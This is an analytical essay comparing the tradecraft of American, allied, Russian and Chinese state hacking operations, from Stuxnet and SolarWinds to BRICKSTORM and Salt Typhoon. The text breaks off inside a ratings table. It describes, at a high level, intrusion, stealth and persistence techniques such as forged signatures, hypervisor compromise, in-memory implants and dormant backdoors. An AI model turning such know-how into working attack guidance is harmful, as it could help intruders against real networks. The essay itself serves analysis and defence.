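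On Healey's account, the hackers hardly cared about being seen, while on Maschmeyer's they were discreet until they had little left to lose. An investigator who arrived late and saw only the mass break-in couldn't tell which account was true. Both men accept that breaking into more networks raises the risk of discovery, so a service that works on a large scale will get caught more often than an equally skilled one that picks a few targets.

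Timothy Neslony, who spent 20 years in American offensive cyber operations, disputes that the trade-off is inevitable. Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is*, blames the way US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, trains and organises its people. Its operational arm has about 6,200 people. Most can use only tools built by others, and only "dozens" can build and adapt tools during an operation. He says these few can deliver speed, intensity and control together. Neslony is arguing for reform and offers experience rather than data. But if he is even roughly right, the best American operators are far more capable than the typical ones, and a randomly chosen American operation would reveal little about what the best few dozen can do.

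### The parts of a service that investigators don't see

*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides the ability to hack into people, exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation. Smeets thinks people matter most, including linguists, lawyers and experts on the target country as well as programmers. He also thinks commentators make too much of zero-days. Joyce similarly said that on any large network, "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days.

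A good service needs extensive preparation to support its exploits. It maps networks to find targets and builds replicas to test its tools on. GCHQ, for instance, keeps a database of the computers that engineers and administrators use in network operations centres around the world, because these people have access to many other systems. Smeets distinguishes this lasting preparation from the servers and web addresses that hackers use to run a single operation and then abandon.

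Investigators mostly recover exploits, tools and abandoned servers, the parts Smeets considers less important. They have to infer the rest from how well an operation fits its target. Intruders who go straight to the right administrator's machine have probably done good research, even if they got in through an old flaw. A clever exploit followed by weeks of aimless searching suggests that the intruders bought or were given a good tool but lacked the organisation to use it well.

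Organisation also affects how many operations a service runs. Militaire Spectator's (2023) review of Smeets's book reproduces a chart that sorts states by their resources and operational constraints, with the "gentle giant" as one type. A service with strict lawyers may leave few traces because it runs few operations, which could easily be mistaken for stealth. But organisations that blur the line between military operations and espionage run a greater risk of exposure, according to the American University review of the same book.

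### What one operation can prove

In the comparisons in the following sections, one excellent operation is proof that a service has a capability, even if the service also ran a careless one. The number of operations reflects how active a service is as well as how skilled it is.

Luck weakens the rule about excellent operations. Maschmeyer thinks that cyberattacks achieve major strategic results only in "unicorn" cases, when the hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mediocre service has a 5% chance of a spectacular success each time it tries. Its chance of at least one is 40% after ten attempts and above 99% after 100. Any service that hacks on a large enough scale will eventually have a spectacular success. This matters especially for China. The Strategist's *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*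 reports that Google's analysts think China runs more campaigns than any other country.

Victims' own errors cause the same problem. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that both attack and defence become easier for organisations that manage complex technology well. A bad defender can therefore make an average attacker look highly skilled. Dwell time is particularly misleading, because an intruder may stay for a year either because his implant is very good or because nobody was looking.

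The rule holds if "excellent" describes the work and not the result. Intruders can get into a network by luck, but they can't write an implant like Equation's that way. The useful test is whether each stage of the operation would have worked against a competent defender. Intruders who entered through a flaw that the victim should have fixed years ago have shown little skill at breaking in, but they may have shown a lot of skill at staying hidden afterwards.

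Even then, the rule proves only that a service had the capability at that time. The service may have bought the decisive tool. Neslony points out that Pegasus, the phone-hacking product of the Israeli company NSO Group, gives average operators powerful capabilities. A bought tool still counts as a capability for defenders, but it is weaker evidence that the service could build the next one itself. And one excellent operation doesn't show how many more the service could run.

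Investigators also have to identify correctly who carried out each operation. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, warned that sophistication may not be enough to establish where an attack came from. If analysts assume that a highly sophisticated anonymous operation must be American, the United States will stay at the top of the ranking partly because of that assumption. The ranking should count only operations whose origin is supported by evidence other than their sophistication.

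The rule about careless operations needs a limit, because otherwise no evidence could count against a service. A single blunder might come from a contractor, a trainee or a team with an impossible deadline. Repeated blunders against important targets, by operators who had time to prepare, are good evidence that the service's typical work is poor. They don't show how good its best work is, since a different team may do it.

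Counts of caught operations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are easy to misread because they rise when a service works harder, when it gets caught more often and when more companies are watching its targets. Counts of zero-days have the same problem. Smeets cites an estimate by Healey that in 2015 and 2016 the US government was keeping probably dozens of new zero-days a year for its own use, not hundreds or thousands. A service that keeps a small stock and saves it for hard targets will score low in any public count, however well its zero-days work.

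## What do the best American, allied and Russian operations look like?

If one excellent operation proves that a service has a capability, we can compare China against a handful of well-studied ones. Investigators have publicly analyzed most of the cases below in detail. These cases show the minimum the services can do, because all of them are old or exposed and the services have presumably kept working since.

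### Sabotage in Iran

Stuxnet is still the standard example. Its target was Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers ran the centrifuges. Such controllers seldom have an internet connection. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) explains that the makers therefore built everything the worm needed into it and had it spread over local networks and USB sticks. It exploited four zero-days in Windows. Its drivers carried the digital signatures of two real companies, so Windows accepted them. On the right controllers, it changed the programming and hid the changes from engineers who inspected it, which no known malware had done before.

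Stuxnet ranks at the top because it required detailed knowledge of one secret factory, which is much harder to get than the zero-days a rich service can buy. Symantec estimated that its makers needed the plant's design documents, a replica of its equipment to test on, and five to ten core developers for about six months, not counting testers and managers. That estimate now looks low, because Symantec later found an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, which was in development by November 2005 and in use by November 2007. It tampered with the plant's valves, while later versions targeted the controllers that spun the centrifuges, according to SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Version 0.5 Targeted Crucial Valves*.

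The later versions also spread far more aggressively. They reached about 100,000 machines, some 40% of them outside Iran, and a small antivirus company in Belarus noticed the worm in June 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built it. Few specialists doubt this, though neither government has admitted it.

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage tool that may be older still. According to The Hacker News (2026), it dates from 2005 and tampered with high-precision calculation software. Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover* lists nuclear reactors and dam design among the uses of that software. The tool spread through a facility so that every computer would produce the same wrong answer, and checking a result on a second machine would not reveal the error.

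Nobody publicly explained fast16 for about two decades, and its origin is less certain than Stuxnet's. The name appears in leaked NSA files with the note "nothing to see here", which suggests that the agency knew the tool and considered it friendly. SecurityWeek reports that SentinelOne found signs of American development. Reversemode (2026), an independent analysis, describes Iran's nuclear programme as a plausible target, partly because Iranian scientists have acknowledged using one of the simulation programs in question. But many engineers outside Iran use such programs too.

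### Forged updates and infected disks

Flame, a spying toolkit that investigators found mostly in the Middle East in 2012, required original mathematics. Windows accepts an update only if it carries a valid Microsoft signature. The signature covers a short fingerprint of the file rather than the file itself, and part of Microsoft's licensing system still computed fingerprints with MD5, an outdated method. Flame's makers constructed two certificates with the same fingerprint. Microsoft signed the harmless one, and they copied the signature to the other, which let them sign software as if they were Microsoft. An infected computer could then offer other computers on its network a fake Windows update.

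Academics had demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008, but when the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined Flame's certificate, he found an unpublished variant of the method. Whoever made Flame therefore employed people who could do new research in cryptography. The Washington Post, again citing unnamed officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel. Kaspersky strengthened this attribution when it found that an early version of Stuxnet shared a module with Flame.

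To build disk implants that survive a complete wipe, the Equation group had to steal or work out the details of each brand's built-in drive software, which manufacturers do not publish. Kaspersky exposed Equation in 2015 and traced its activity back to at least 2001. A year later, hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published stolen tools with code that matched Equation's. The Intercept then found that an unusual 16-character string in one of those tools also appeared in a classified NSA manual. This evidence makes Equation's attribution to the NSA one of the best supported in the field.

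### Operation Triangulation

A more recent case is Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky revealed in June 2023. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who investigated it for the company, call it the most sophisticated attack chain they have ever seen. It began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without a click or any visible sign to its owner. The operators used four zero-days to gain full control of the phone.

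Recent iPhones have a chip-level barrier that protects the most sensitive memory even from an intruder who already controls the core of the operating system. The operators bypassed it using a feature of Apple's chip that Apple's own software does not use. The feature works only if each piece of data comes with the right checksum, and the rule for computing it was not public. Larin and colleagues searched firmware and published source code but found no mention of the feature. They do not know how the attackers learned of it, but say Apple may once have revealed it by mistake. Stolen design documents or an inside source would also explain it.

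The operators were careful in most respects. Their code erased its own traces and checked each victim's phone before it fetched the spyware. But they targeted dozens of employees at Kaspersky, a company that hunts spyware, and Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. The malicious attachments were gone, so investigators worked from weak signs such as recently changed folders that were empty. The operators had been active since at least 2019, according to Malpedia, a malware catalogue from a German research institute.

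Kaspersky did not blame any country. Russia's FSB blamed the NSA on the day the campaign became public and accused Apple of helping, but RFE/RL noted that the FSB gave no evidence. The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023) reported that Apple denied ever having built a backdoor for a government and that the NSA declined to comment.

Better evidence arrived in March 2026, when Google and the mobile security company iVerify described Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that exploits more than 20 flaws. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) found that one of the kit's five exploits against the core of the operating system is an updated version of one used in Triangulation. In a separate statement, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author wrote both. iVerify's co-founder thinks Coruna was very likely built by or for the US government, though he calls American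 origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

The evidence linking Triangulation to Coruna is strong, and the evidence linking Coruna to the United States is moderate. Even if both links are real, they show only who wrote the exploits, not who used them. A contractor could have supplied several allied governments, any of which might have spied on Kaspersky. The evidence therefore supports calling the operation "probably Western" but not attributing it to a particular country.

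Coruna also shows that the developers carried on within months of Kaspersky revealing Triangulation, although losing a set of four zero-days would cripple many services. After the exposure, they wrote two of Coruna's exploits and added support for chips that Apple released in the autumn of 2023.

### What China says about the NSA

Chinese accusations might fill some of the gap that Western companies leave. In October 2025 the MSS said it had solid evidence that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the official time that China's telecoms, finance and power networks depend on. China's national computer emergency team also published a technical account. According to the team, the intruders started with the phones of the centre's staff in 2022, moved on to its computers and used 42 different tools, one of which resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit from the Shadow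 Brokers leak.

That is much more than the FSB offered about the iPhones. The comparison with DanderSpritz is weak evidence, though, because the toolkit has been public since 2017 and anyone could have borrowed from it. China's Foreign Ministry also claims that the NSA was preparing to disrupt the centre, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. If that is true, the operation would be an American counterpart to Volt Typhoon, but access to a timekeeping centre would also be useful for espionage.

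The article gives less evidence for its other cases. An unnamed expert describes a group called NightEagle, which stole email from one organisation for nearly a year and targets Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. A second group reportedly reached large numbers of government computers through contractors. Feng also cites a Chinese count of more than 270,000 foreign cyberattacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games, a number so large that it almost certainly includes automated probes. The Chinese company 360 says it traced clues to the NSA's hacking unit, but the article gives no details that an outsider could check.

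For the yardstick, these accusations add little, because they give few ways of judging how well the intruders worked.

### The best Russian operations

The SVR's SolarWinds operation is the Russian operation most like the best Western ones. By September 2019 the hackers were inside SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks. They put a program on the company's machines that detected when engineers began to build a new version of Orion, swapped in one altered file, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the altered version and shipped it to about 18,000 customers in the spring of 2020.

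The hidden code lay idle for up to two weeks after installation and disguised its traffic as Orion's. Of the 18,000 possible victims, the SVR pursued only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. It prepared its follow-up tools separately for each machine, and in June 2020 it removed its code from SolarWinds' build system. The operation showed rare patience and restraint, which are hard to maintain with so many potential targets, but it didn't need mathematics like Flame's.

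FireEye, a security company, uncovered the operation in December 2020 after its staff noticed that somebody had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. As in Triangulation, the operators had picked a victim that investigates hacking. The US government formally blamed the SVR in April 2021, and allies supported the finding.

The FSB's best-known tool is Snake, an implant used by the hackers known as Turla. According to the American and allied agencies that analysed it in 2023, the FSB began building it in late 2003. Infected computers relayed data for one another in disguised traffic, so files from a foreign ministry might cross several countries on the way to Russia. Security companies described Snake publicly in 2014. The FSB revised it and kept using it for another nine years, until the FBI sent infected machines a command that made Snake overwrite itself. Fortune (2023)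 reported that Snake had by then turned up in more than 50 countries.

Snake's developers also made careless mistakes. They chose an encryption key far too short to be secure. In a few hurried installations they forgot to remove function names and their own comments from the code, which helped investigators understand it.

Turla also steals from other hackers. In 2019 British and American agencies revealed that it had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them against the group's victims and others. Microsoft reported in 2024 that Turla had done much the same to hackers based in Pakistan, and had used their access to get into Afghan government networks. Turla benefits from the other hackers' work, and anyone who discovers the intrusion will probably blame the wrong country. To do this, Turla has to break into the systems of people who understand hacking, although they don't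 necessarily guard their own servers well.

The GRU's group Sandworm is the Russian benchmark for physical effects. In December 2015, after at least six months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies, it opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. It also wrecked equipment the companies needed for recovery. A year later, its custom malware sent commands directly to grid equipment and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that Sandworm had intended worse damage, but a component meant to disable protective equipment failed because of a programming error. In October 2022, the group caused another outage using control software already on the victim's system. The attribution of the first two attacks is firm because a 2020 US indictment named GRU officers for them.

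Stuxnet was the finer piece of work, but Sandworm has caused blackouts repeatedly, and partly in wartime.

### Russian services in 2025 and 2026

Russia's hackers now devote much of their effort to the war in Ukraine, and the quality of their work varies a good deal. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a zero-day in Microsoft Office that the GRU's Fancy Bear exploited early in the year. The flaw was in how Office decides which embedded objects are safe to load, so a malicious document could run the hackers' code with almost no action by the victim. Fancy Bear had registered its servers about two weeks before the flaw became public. Its targets included a defence ministry, a parliament and a national weather service, whose data help plan drone and artillery strikes.

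Turla is still very good. It has rebuilt Kazuar, an older implant, so that only one machine in each infected network communicates with the outside, which leaves defenders much less traffic to notice. The implant gets its commands from hacked legitimate websites, so defenders have no fixed server to block.

Gamaredon, another Russian group, relied for months on a known flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program that doesn't update itself. The group changes the format of its malware almost monthly, usually after defenders have learned to spot the previous one. Trend Micro classes this as high-tempo espionage. It gets results against Ukrainian offices in wartime, but it is far less sophisticated than the SolarWinds operation.

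Simple methods also work against important people. The MIVD found that a Russian group was using phishing to try to get into the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of officials, soldiers and dignitaries worldwide, and that it succeeded with several Dutch government employees. Once the group controls an account, it can receive messages meant for the victim.

The MIVD and the AIVD exposed another group, Laundry Bear, in May 2025, after it had stolen contact details of Dutch police staff. The group kept operating. Later that year, according to Trend Micro, a foreign country detained a Russian at the request of the United States over his alleged role in the group.

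Russia's best teams have kept their skills, but none of the operations in these reports is as ambitious as SolarWinds. The services may be busy with Ukraine, or they may be running a similar operation that nobody has found yet, just as nobody found SolarWinds for 15 months.

### Leaks, arrests and a hacked camera

The same services have suffered some of the worst security failures on record. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents. Three years later the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, was soon used in North Korea's WannaCry attack and Russia's NotPetya. It is still unclear who the Shadow Brokers were. Reuters reported in 2016 that investigators were pursuing the theory that an NSA operator had mistakenly left tools on a remote computer.

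The CIA also lost a collection of its hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published in 2017 under the name Vault 7. A court later convicted a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, of the theft. The agency's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the hacking unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. The CIA might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the tools.

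The Americans and their allies still have not solved the problem. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The tools were meant only for the US government and selected allies. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

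Coruna spread even further. Google first saw a surveillance company's customer using parts of it in February 2025. Nextgov reports that suspected Russian spies then used it on Ukrainian websites, and that criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency from Chinese speakers. How it got out is unknown, and the Justice Department's account of the Williams case doesn't mention it.

Russian failures have been more embarrassing. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU men in The Hague beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Their rented car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi. One man was carrying a receipt for a taxi ride from a GRU building to a Moscow airport, and a laptop held records of earlier trips to other targets. Western intelligence officials told Wired in 2023 that one of the four, a hacker named Evgenii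 Serebriakov, had gone on to lead the GRU hacking unit Sandworm.

The SVR's hackers did no better at protecting their own offices. Dutch journalists revealed in 2018 that the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, had broken into the network of the SVR's group, Cozy Bear, in 2014. The AIVD watched the hackers attack the US State Department and took over a security camera in the corridor outside their room, which let it identify people coming and going. This was an excellent allied operation as well as a Russian failure, but the same Russian group still managed to break into SolarWinds in 2019.

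The American failures came mostly from insiders, while the Russian ones came from officers in the field or badly guarded networks. This difference may partly reflect who publishes their findings, since the people best placed to catch an NSA operator's mistakes are in Beijing and Moscow.

### The standard for the top tier

| Operation | What was rare about it | How long it stayed hidden | Who was responsible |
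|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Knowledge of one secret plant; physical damage | Over two and a half years, counting version 0.5 | United States and Israel, very likely |
| Flame | Unpublished cryptography | At least two years | United States and Israel, likely |
| Equation | Implants in the built-in software of disks | About 14 years | NSA, very likely |
| Triangulation | Use of an unknown chip feature | About four years | A Western service, probably |
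| SolarWinds | Tampering inside a supplier; restraint | About 15 months | SVR, firm |
| Snake | A covert network that survived exposure | About ten years | FSB, firm |
| Ukrainian power grid | Repeated physical effects | At least six months before the first blackout | GRU, firm |

The times refer to a tool or campaign, and any single victim may have had the intruder for a much shorter period.

The best operations stand out for their technical skill, stealth and persistence. The most important skill is knowing things that aren't publicly documented, such as the layout of Natanz or the hidden feature in Apple's chip. Stealth is most impressive against victims with competent defenders, such as FireEye and Kaspersky. Persistence includes the ability to continue after exposure, as the makers of Snake and Coruna did. Causing physical effects is a separate achievement and isn't required, since the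 FSB and the SVR rank among the best for their spying alone.

Scale is not a requirement. The SVR could have entered thousands of networks through Orion and was better hidden because it did not.

These services could have superb operational security within a single operation, but none of them maintained it across the whole organisation for several years. A leaked toolkit or an officer carrying a taxi receipt is therefore no reason to rank China below the best, any more than it is for the NSA or the GRU. To match the best, China needs at least one operation that shows rare knowledge and stays hidden for a long time from people looking for it.

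## How good are the best Chinese operations?

The Chinese operation most like SolarWinds is the 2023 theft of American officials' email, in which hackers used a software supplier's own signature against its customers. Four other cases deserve comparison with the best Western and Russian work: UNC3886's break-ins to virtualisation software and network equipment, the BRICKSTORM intrusions, and the long campaigns of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. None involved sabotage, but they are strong evidence that China can match anyone at staying inside networks, at least where nobody monitors the equipment closely.

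### A master key to government email

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and about 500 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated major breaches for the US government.

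When someone logs in to an online mail service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is. Microsoft signs these tokens with secret keys. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft made in 2016, so the group could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant it also worked for business and government mailboxes. The group could therefore open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

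Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that the group had a quantum computer that could break encryption. Microsoft suspects a connection with a 2021 break-in, when the group entered its corporate network through the device of an engineer at a company Microsoft had just bought. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a file recording a system crash. Six months later it admitted publicly that it had never found such a file containing the key.

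Microsoft thinks the group may have discovered the flaw by trial and error, which would mean luck played a part. But the hackers had been interested in login systems for 14 years, so they probably had a good idea of what to try. Google linked the group to Operation Aurora, a series of break-ins in 2009 in which the intruders looked for login source code, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their keys. Investigators also connect the group with the 2011 theft of the secrets behind RSA's login codes, which tens of millions of people used.

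The group was also restrained. The key would have worked on other Microsoft services, and Microsoft believes the hackers kept their list of targets short to lower the risk of detection. The SVR showed similar restraint with SolarWinds.

Storm-0558 did much worse than the SVR at staying hidden. The State Department had paid for a premium log that few, if any, other victims had, and its analysts had written a rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated it anyway. They first noticed something odd on 15 June, a month after the earliest access Microsoft had identified. The department initially told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June. If that is right, the department caught them within days. Elsewhere, the intruders kept access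 to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft's poor security made the operation much easier. The company had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing old consumer keys that year after the manual process caused a large outage. It also had no alarm for keys that were too old. Other big cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack, and the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft's poor security also helped the SVR, which got into the company's corporate email and source code in a breach disclosed in January 2024.

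The group's use of the old key would therefore have failed against a competent defender. The theft of the key is harder to assess because it remains unexplained and could have been either brilliant or easy. But American investigators were impressed by the group's knowledge of login systems, and the FBI and CISA judged the campaign highly sophisticated.

The group's operational security was weaker. According to Microsoft, an earlier disruption had forced the group to use cruder servers than usual. One belonged to an American hosting company, and investigators had a copy of the server's disk within a week of the discovery. The group also kept trying to use the key after Microsoft disabled it. No legitimate system was still signing tokens with that key, so these attempts helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had gone.

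### UNC3886

UNC3886 has repeatedly used zero-days against products that large organisations depend on, which is better evidence of technical skill than one stolen key. Many of its targets run virtualisation software. In these systems, a hypervisor lets one physical machine run many virtual ones, and a separate management server controls them all. Companies usually install their security software inside the virtual machines, so an intruder who controls the hypervisor operates at a layer below that software.

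*VMware ESXi Zero-Day Used by Chinese Espionage Actor* (Marvi, Slaybaugh and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw that let the group UNC3886 issue privileged commands to virtual machines from a hypervisor it had already taken over. How the group had reached vCenter, VMware's management server, was still unknown. Marvi, Chew and Boonyakarn (2024), in *Chinese Espionage Group UNC3886 Found Exploiting CVE-2023-34048 Since Late 2021*, found the answer in log files, which recorded a vCenter service crashing minutes before the group's backdoors appeared. They matched the crashes to a flaw that VMware fixed only in October 2023, and they estimate that the group had access to it for roughly a year and a half before the fix.

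VMware's software normally keeps a detailed memory file after such a crash. Most of these files were missing, so the group had probably deleted them to cover its tracks. But it usually left the log entries, which were enough to reveal the flaw.

The Record's *China-linked hackers exploit Fortinet zero-day* describes how the group also got into a central management device that was reachable from the internet, then used a zero-day to put malware on Fortinet firewalls. *Ghost in the Router* (Tse, Jozwiak and colleagues, 2025) describes finding the group on Juniper routers. Few publicly documented groups have compromised so many kinds of specialised equipment.

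The group's persistence tools were less original. Mandiant found that it used publicly available rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. That may have been a sensible way to save effort, but it is weaker evidence of skill than Equation's disk implants. The attribution is also less firm than for SolarWinds. Researchers pointed to China because of the group's choice of victims and its use of malware and techniques that Chinese hackers had used before.

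The most useful evidence of UNC3886's ability became public in February 2026, when the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* reported that the group had attacked all four of the country's major telecoms companies. The group used a zero-day to get past a firewall in one case and rootkits to hide and keep its access in another. The statement calls the group highly capable but doesn't attribute it to a country.

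The victim companies deserve more credit here than Microsoft, because they detected the intruders themselves and told the government. More than 100 people from six agencies then worked with them for over eleven months to limit the group's movements and close its access. The hackers took a small amount of technical data, probably about the networks, and reached a few critical systems, but did not get far enough to disrupt services. Investigators found no evidence that they had taken customer records.

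Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) that UNC3886 does not give up easily after discovery. But the best Western and Russian operations also stayed hidden for a long time before they were discovered. Singapore has not published how long UNC3886 was in the companies' networks before they noticed. The case proves that the group can break into well-defended networks, but not that it can stay in them unseen.

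### BRICKSTORM

The BRICKSTORM intrusions are the best Chinese example of stealth. Since March 2025 Mandiant has investigated them at American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and suppliers of online software. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report in *Another BRICKSTORM* that the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. They attribute the intrusions to a group they call UNC5221 and closely related clusters, all of which they suspect of links to China.

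Assured (2025) compares BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days with an average of 11 days for cyberattacks in general. That exaggerates the achievement, because the general figure includes criminals who soon reveal themselves with a ransom demand. Mandiant's median for espionage in 2025 is a fairer comparison, and BRICKSTORM's average is still more than three times as long. That average may be too low, because it leaves out victims who have not yet noticed the intrusion. In The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, predicted that many organisations that looked for the intruders would find they had been there for some time.

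Investigators usually couldn't establish how the intruders had got in, because the logs from the time of the break-in had expired. In at least one case, the intruders used a zero-day. They typically put BRICKSTORM on a network appliance, disguised as part of the appliance's own software, and then moved to VMware servers with valid passwords that they had probably captured during the intrusion.

The intruders were careful once inside. On one vCenter server they installed a password-stealing component entirely in memory, which avoided the restart and the altered settings file that such a change normally requires. In at least two cases they copied the virtual disks of servers that hold a company's passwords and read the files without switching the copies on, so the security software on them never ran. Other hackers had already used this trick, and the intruders' methods of reading email in bulk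 weren't new either. For the email methods, Google refers defenders to a guide it wrote about the SVR. This is expert work, but it didn't require the rare knowledge behind Flame or Triangulation.

The intruders' response to being discovered by one victim is more impressive. While the victim was investigating, the intruders installed a fresh copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal server, with a timer that kept it silent until a set date months later, far longer than the SVR's SolarWinds code lay idle. They were watching the investigation and preparing to outlast it. A competent defender who had finished an ordinary clean-up might well have missed the new copy.

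The group's operational security was also very good. Mandiant never saw it use the same control domain or malware sample for two victims, so discovering one intrusion did not expose the others. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups. The intruders' hours were still a small clue, because they copied servers mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing.

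Many victims were partly at fault because they had left the appliances off their equipment lists, kept them out of their central logs and assigned no one to monitor them. But even a careful company would have had a blind spot, because these devices can't run the usual security software. The intruders were very good at hiding, though hiding on these devices was fairly easy.

The group's targets also suggest aims beyond ordinary spying. Yoder and colleagues think that data stolen from technology companies could help the group develop new zero-days, and that breaching suppliers of online software could give it access to their customers' systems. Another cluster, UNC6201, has since used BRICKSTORM. According to *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT*, a Google report from February 2026, this cluster exploited a zero-day in a Dell product that protects virtual machines against data loss.

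### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon has kept access to some networks for even longer, at least five years according to a February 2024 report by American agencies and their Five Eyes partners. It has broken into energy, water, transport and telecoms companies, largely through routers, VPN gateways and other common devices.

The hackers' methods are mostly simple. They log in with valid passwords and "live off the land", using software already on the victim's network. Many small utilities have old equipment and nobody to monitor it, which made the hackers' work much easier. Their patience is more unusual. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on the risk of war between the United States and China, explains that preparing a network for attack is hard to distinguish from spying on it. But a water company has few secrets that would justify five years of spying, so preparation for a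 crisis is the better explanation.

The group also survived exposure. After American authorities broke up its network of hijacked devices, it built a new one, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. He describes research into a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. His sources told him it had also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities.

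In August, federal authorities disrupted a similar Chinese operation, Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*. Court records revealed that it had used compromised internet-connected devices for years against the Energy Department and power companies. The victims overlap, so it would be unwise to count the two reports as separate successes.

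The nearest Russian counterpart to Volt Typhoon is the FSB's Snake implant, which also outlasted its exposure. Volt Typhoon's recovery is impressive too, but it took less engineering because the group could replace the routers it lost with other badly secured ones, which are plentiful, while the FSB had to keep improving a complex implant.

### Does Salt Typhoon's success count as sophistication?

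Salt Typhoon may have produced the most valuable intelligence of the five, and as far as anyone knows it did so through flaws that its victims could have fixed. In the 13-country advisory of August 2025, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell defenders to fix five of these flaws first. One is the flaw from 2018. Two are 2023 flaws in Cisco equipment that intruders use together, the first to create an administrator account without logging in and the second to take full control of the device. The other two are in edge devices from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks.

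The advisory reports that the agencies had not seen Salt Typhoon use any zero-days, but it also describes the intruders' ways in as "a critical information gap". Nobody knows how some of the break-ins began, so a few zero-days could be missing from the record. The advisory therefore doesn't prove that Salt Typhoon needed no zero-days, although people often cite it as proof.

The intruders' later work required a good understanding of telecoms networks. They rerouted data, used the accounts of automatic backup systems to reach more routers, and ran tools in a small Linux environment that some Cisco devices provide. They often attacked many devices at once and sometimes came back to individual ones later. But they had habits that help defenders find them. For instance, the remote-login ports they opened often had numbers ending in 22.

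The public learned of the group's presence in American phone companies only in the autumn of 2024, years after its campaign began. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, later said that the agency's staff had first noticed the group in government networks, before they understood how large the campaign was. The phone companies had therefore missed the intruders for a long time. They had also left old flaws unpatched on equipment that carries other people's calls. That is a serious failing, although replacing or restarting a router in the middle of a national network is much harder than updating a laptop.

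A spy agency's job is to collect information, so its government has no reason to care whether the code was elegant. If the NSA had used a 2018 flaw to follow the calls of senior Chinese officials, few people in Washington would consider the operation second-rate. By Buchanan's principle of conserving sophistication, using a zero-day here would even have been a mistake, since an older flaw was enough.

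Salt Typhoon is poor evidence that China can break into a well-defended network. A phone company that had patched its routers and monitored their settings would have stopped the known methods of entry, and nobody knows what the group would have tried next. The campaign is excellent evidence of scale, persistence and skill in choosing targets, and fairly good evidence of technical skill inside telecoms networks.

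### The five cases against the best Western and Russian work

These ratings are judgments from the public record, on the six qualities of tradecraft:

| Quality | Storm-0558 | UNC3886 | BRICKSTORM | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | High, but the key theft is unexplained | High; several zero-days | High | Moderate | Low at entry, good afterwards |
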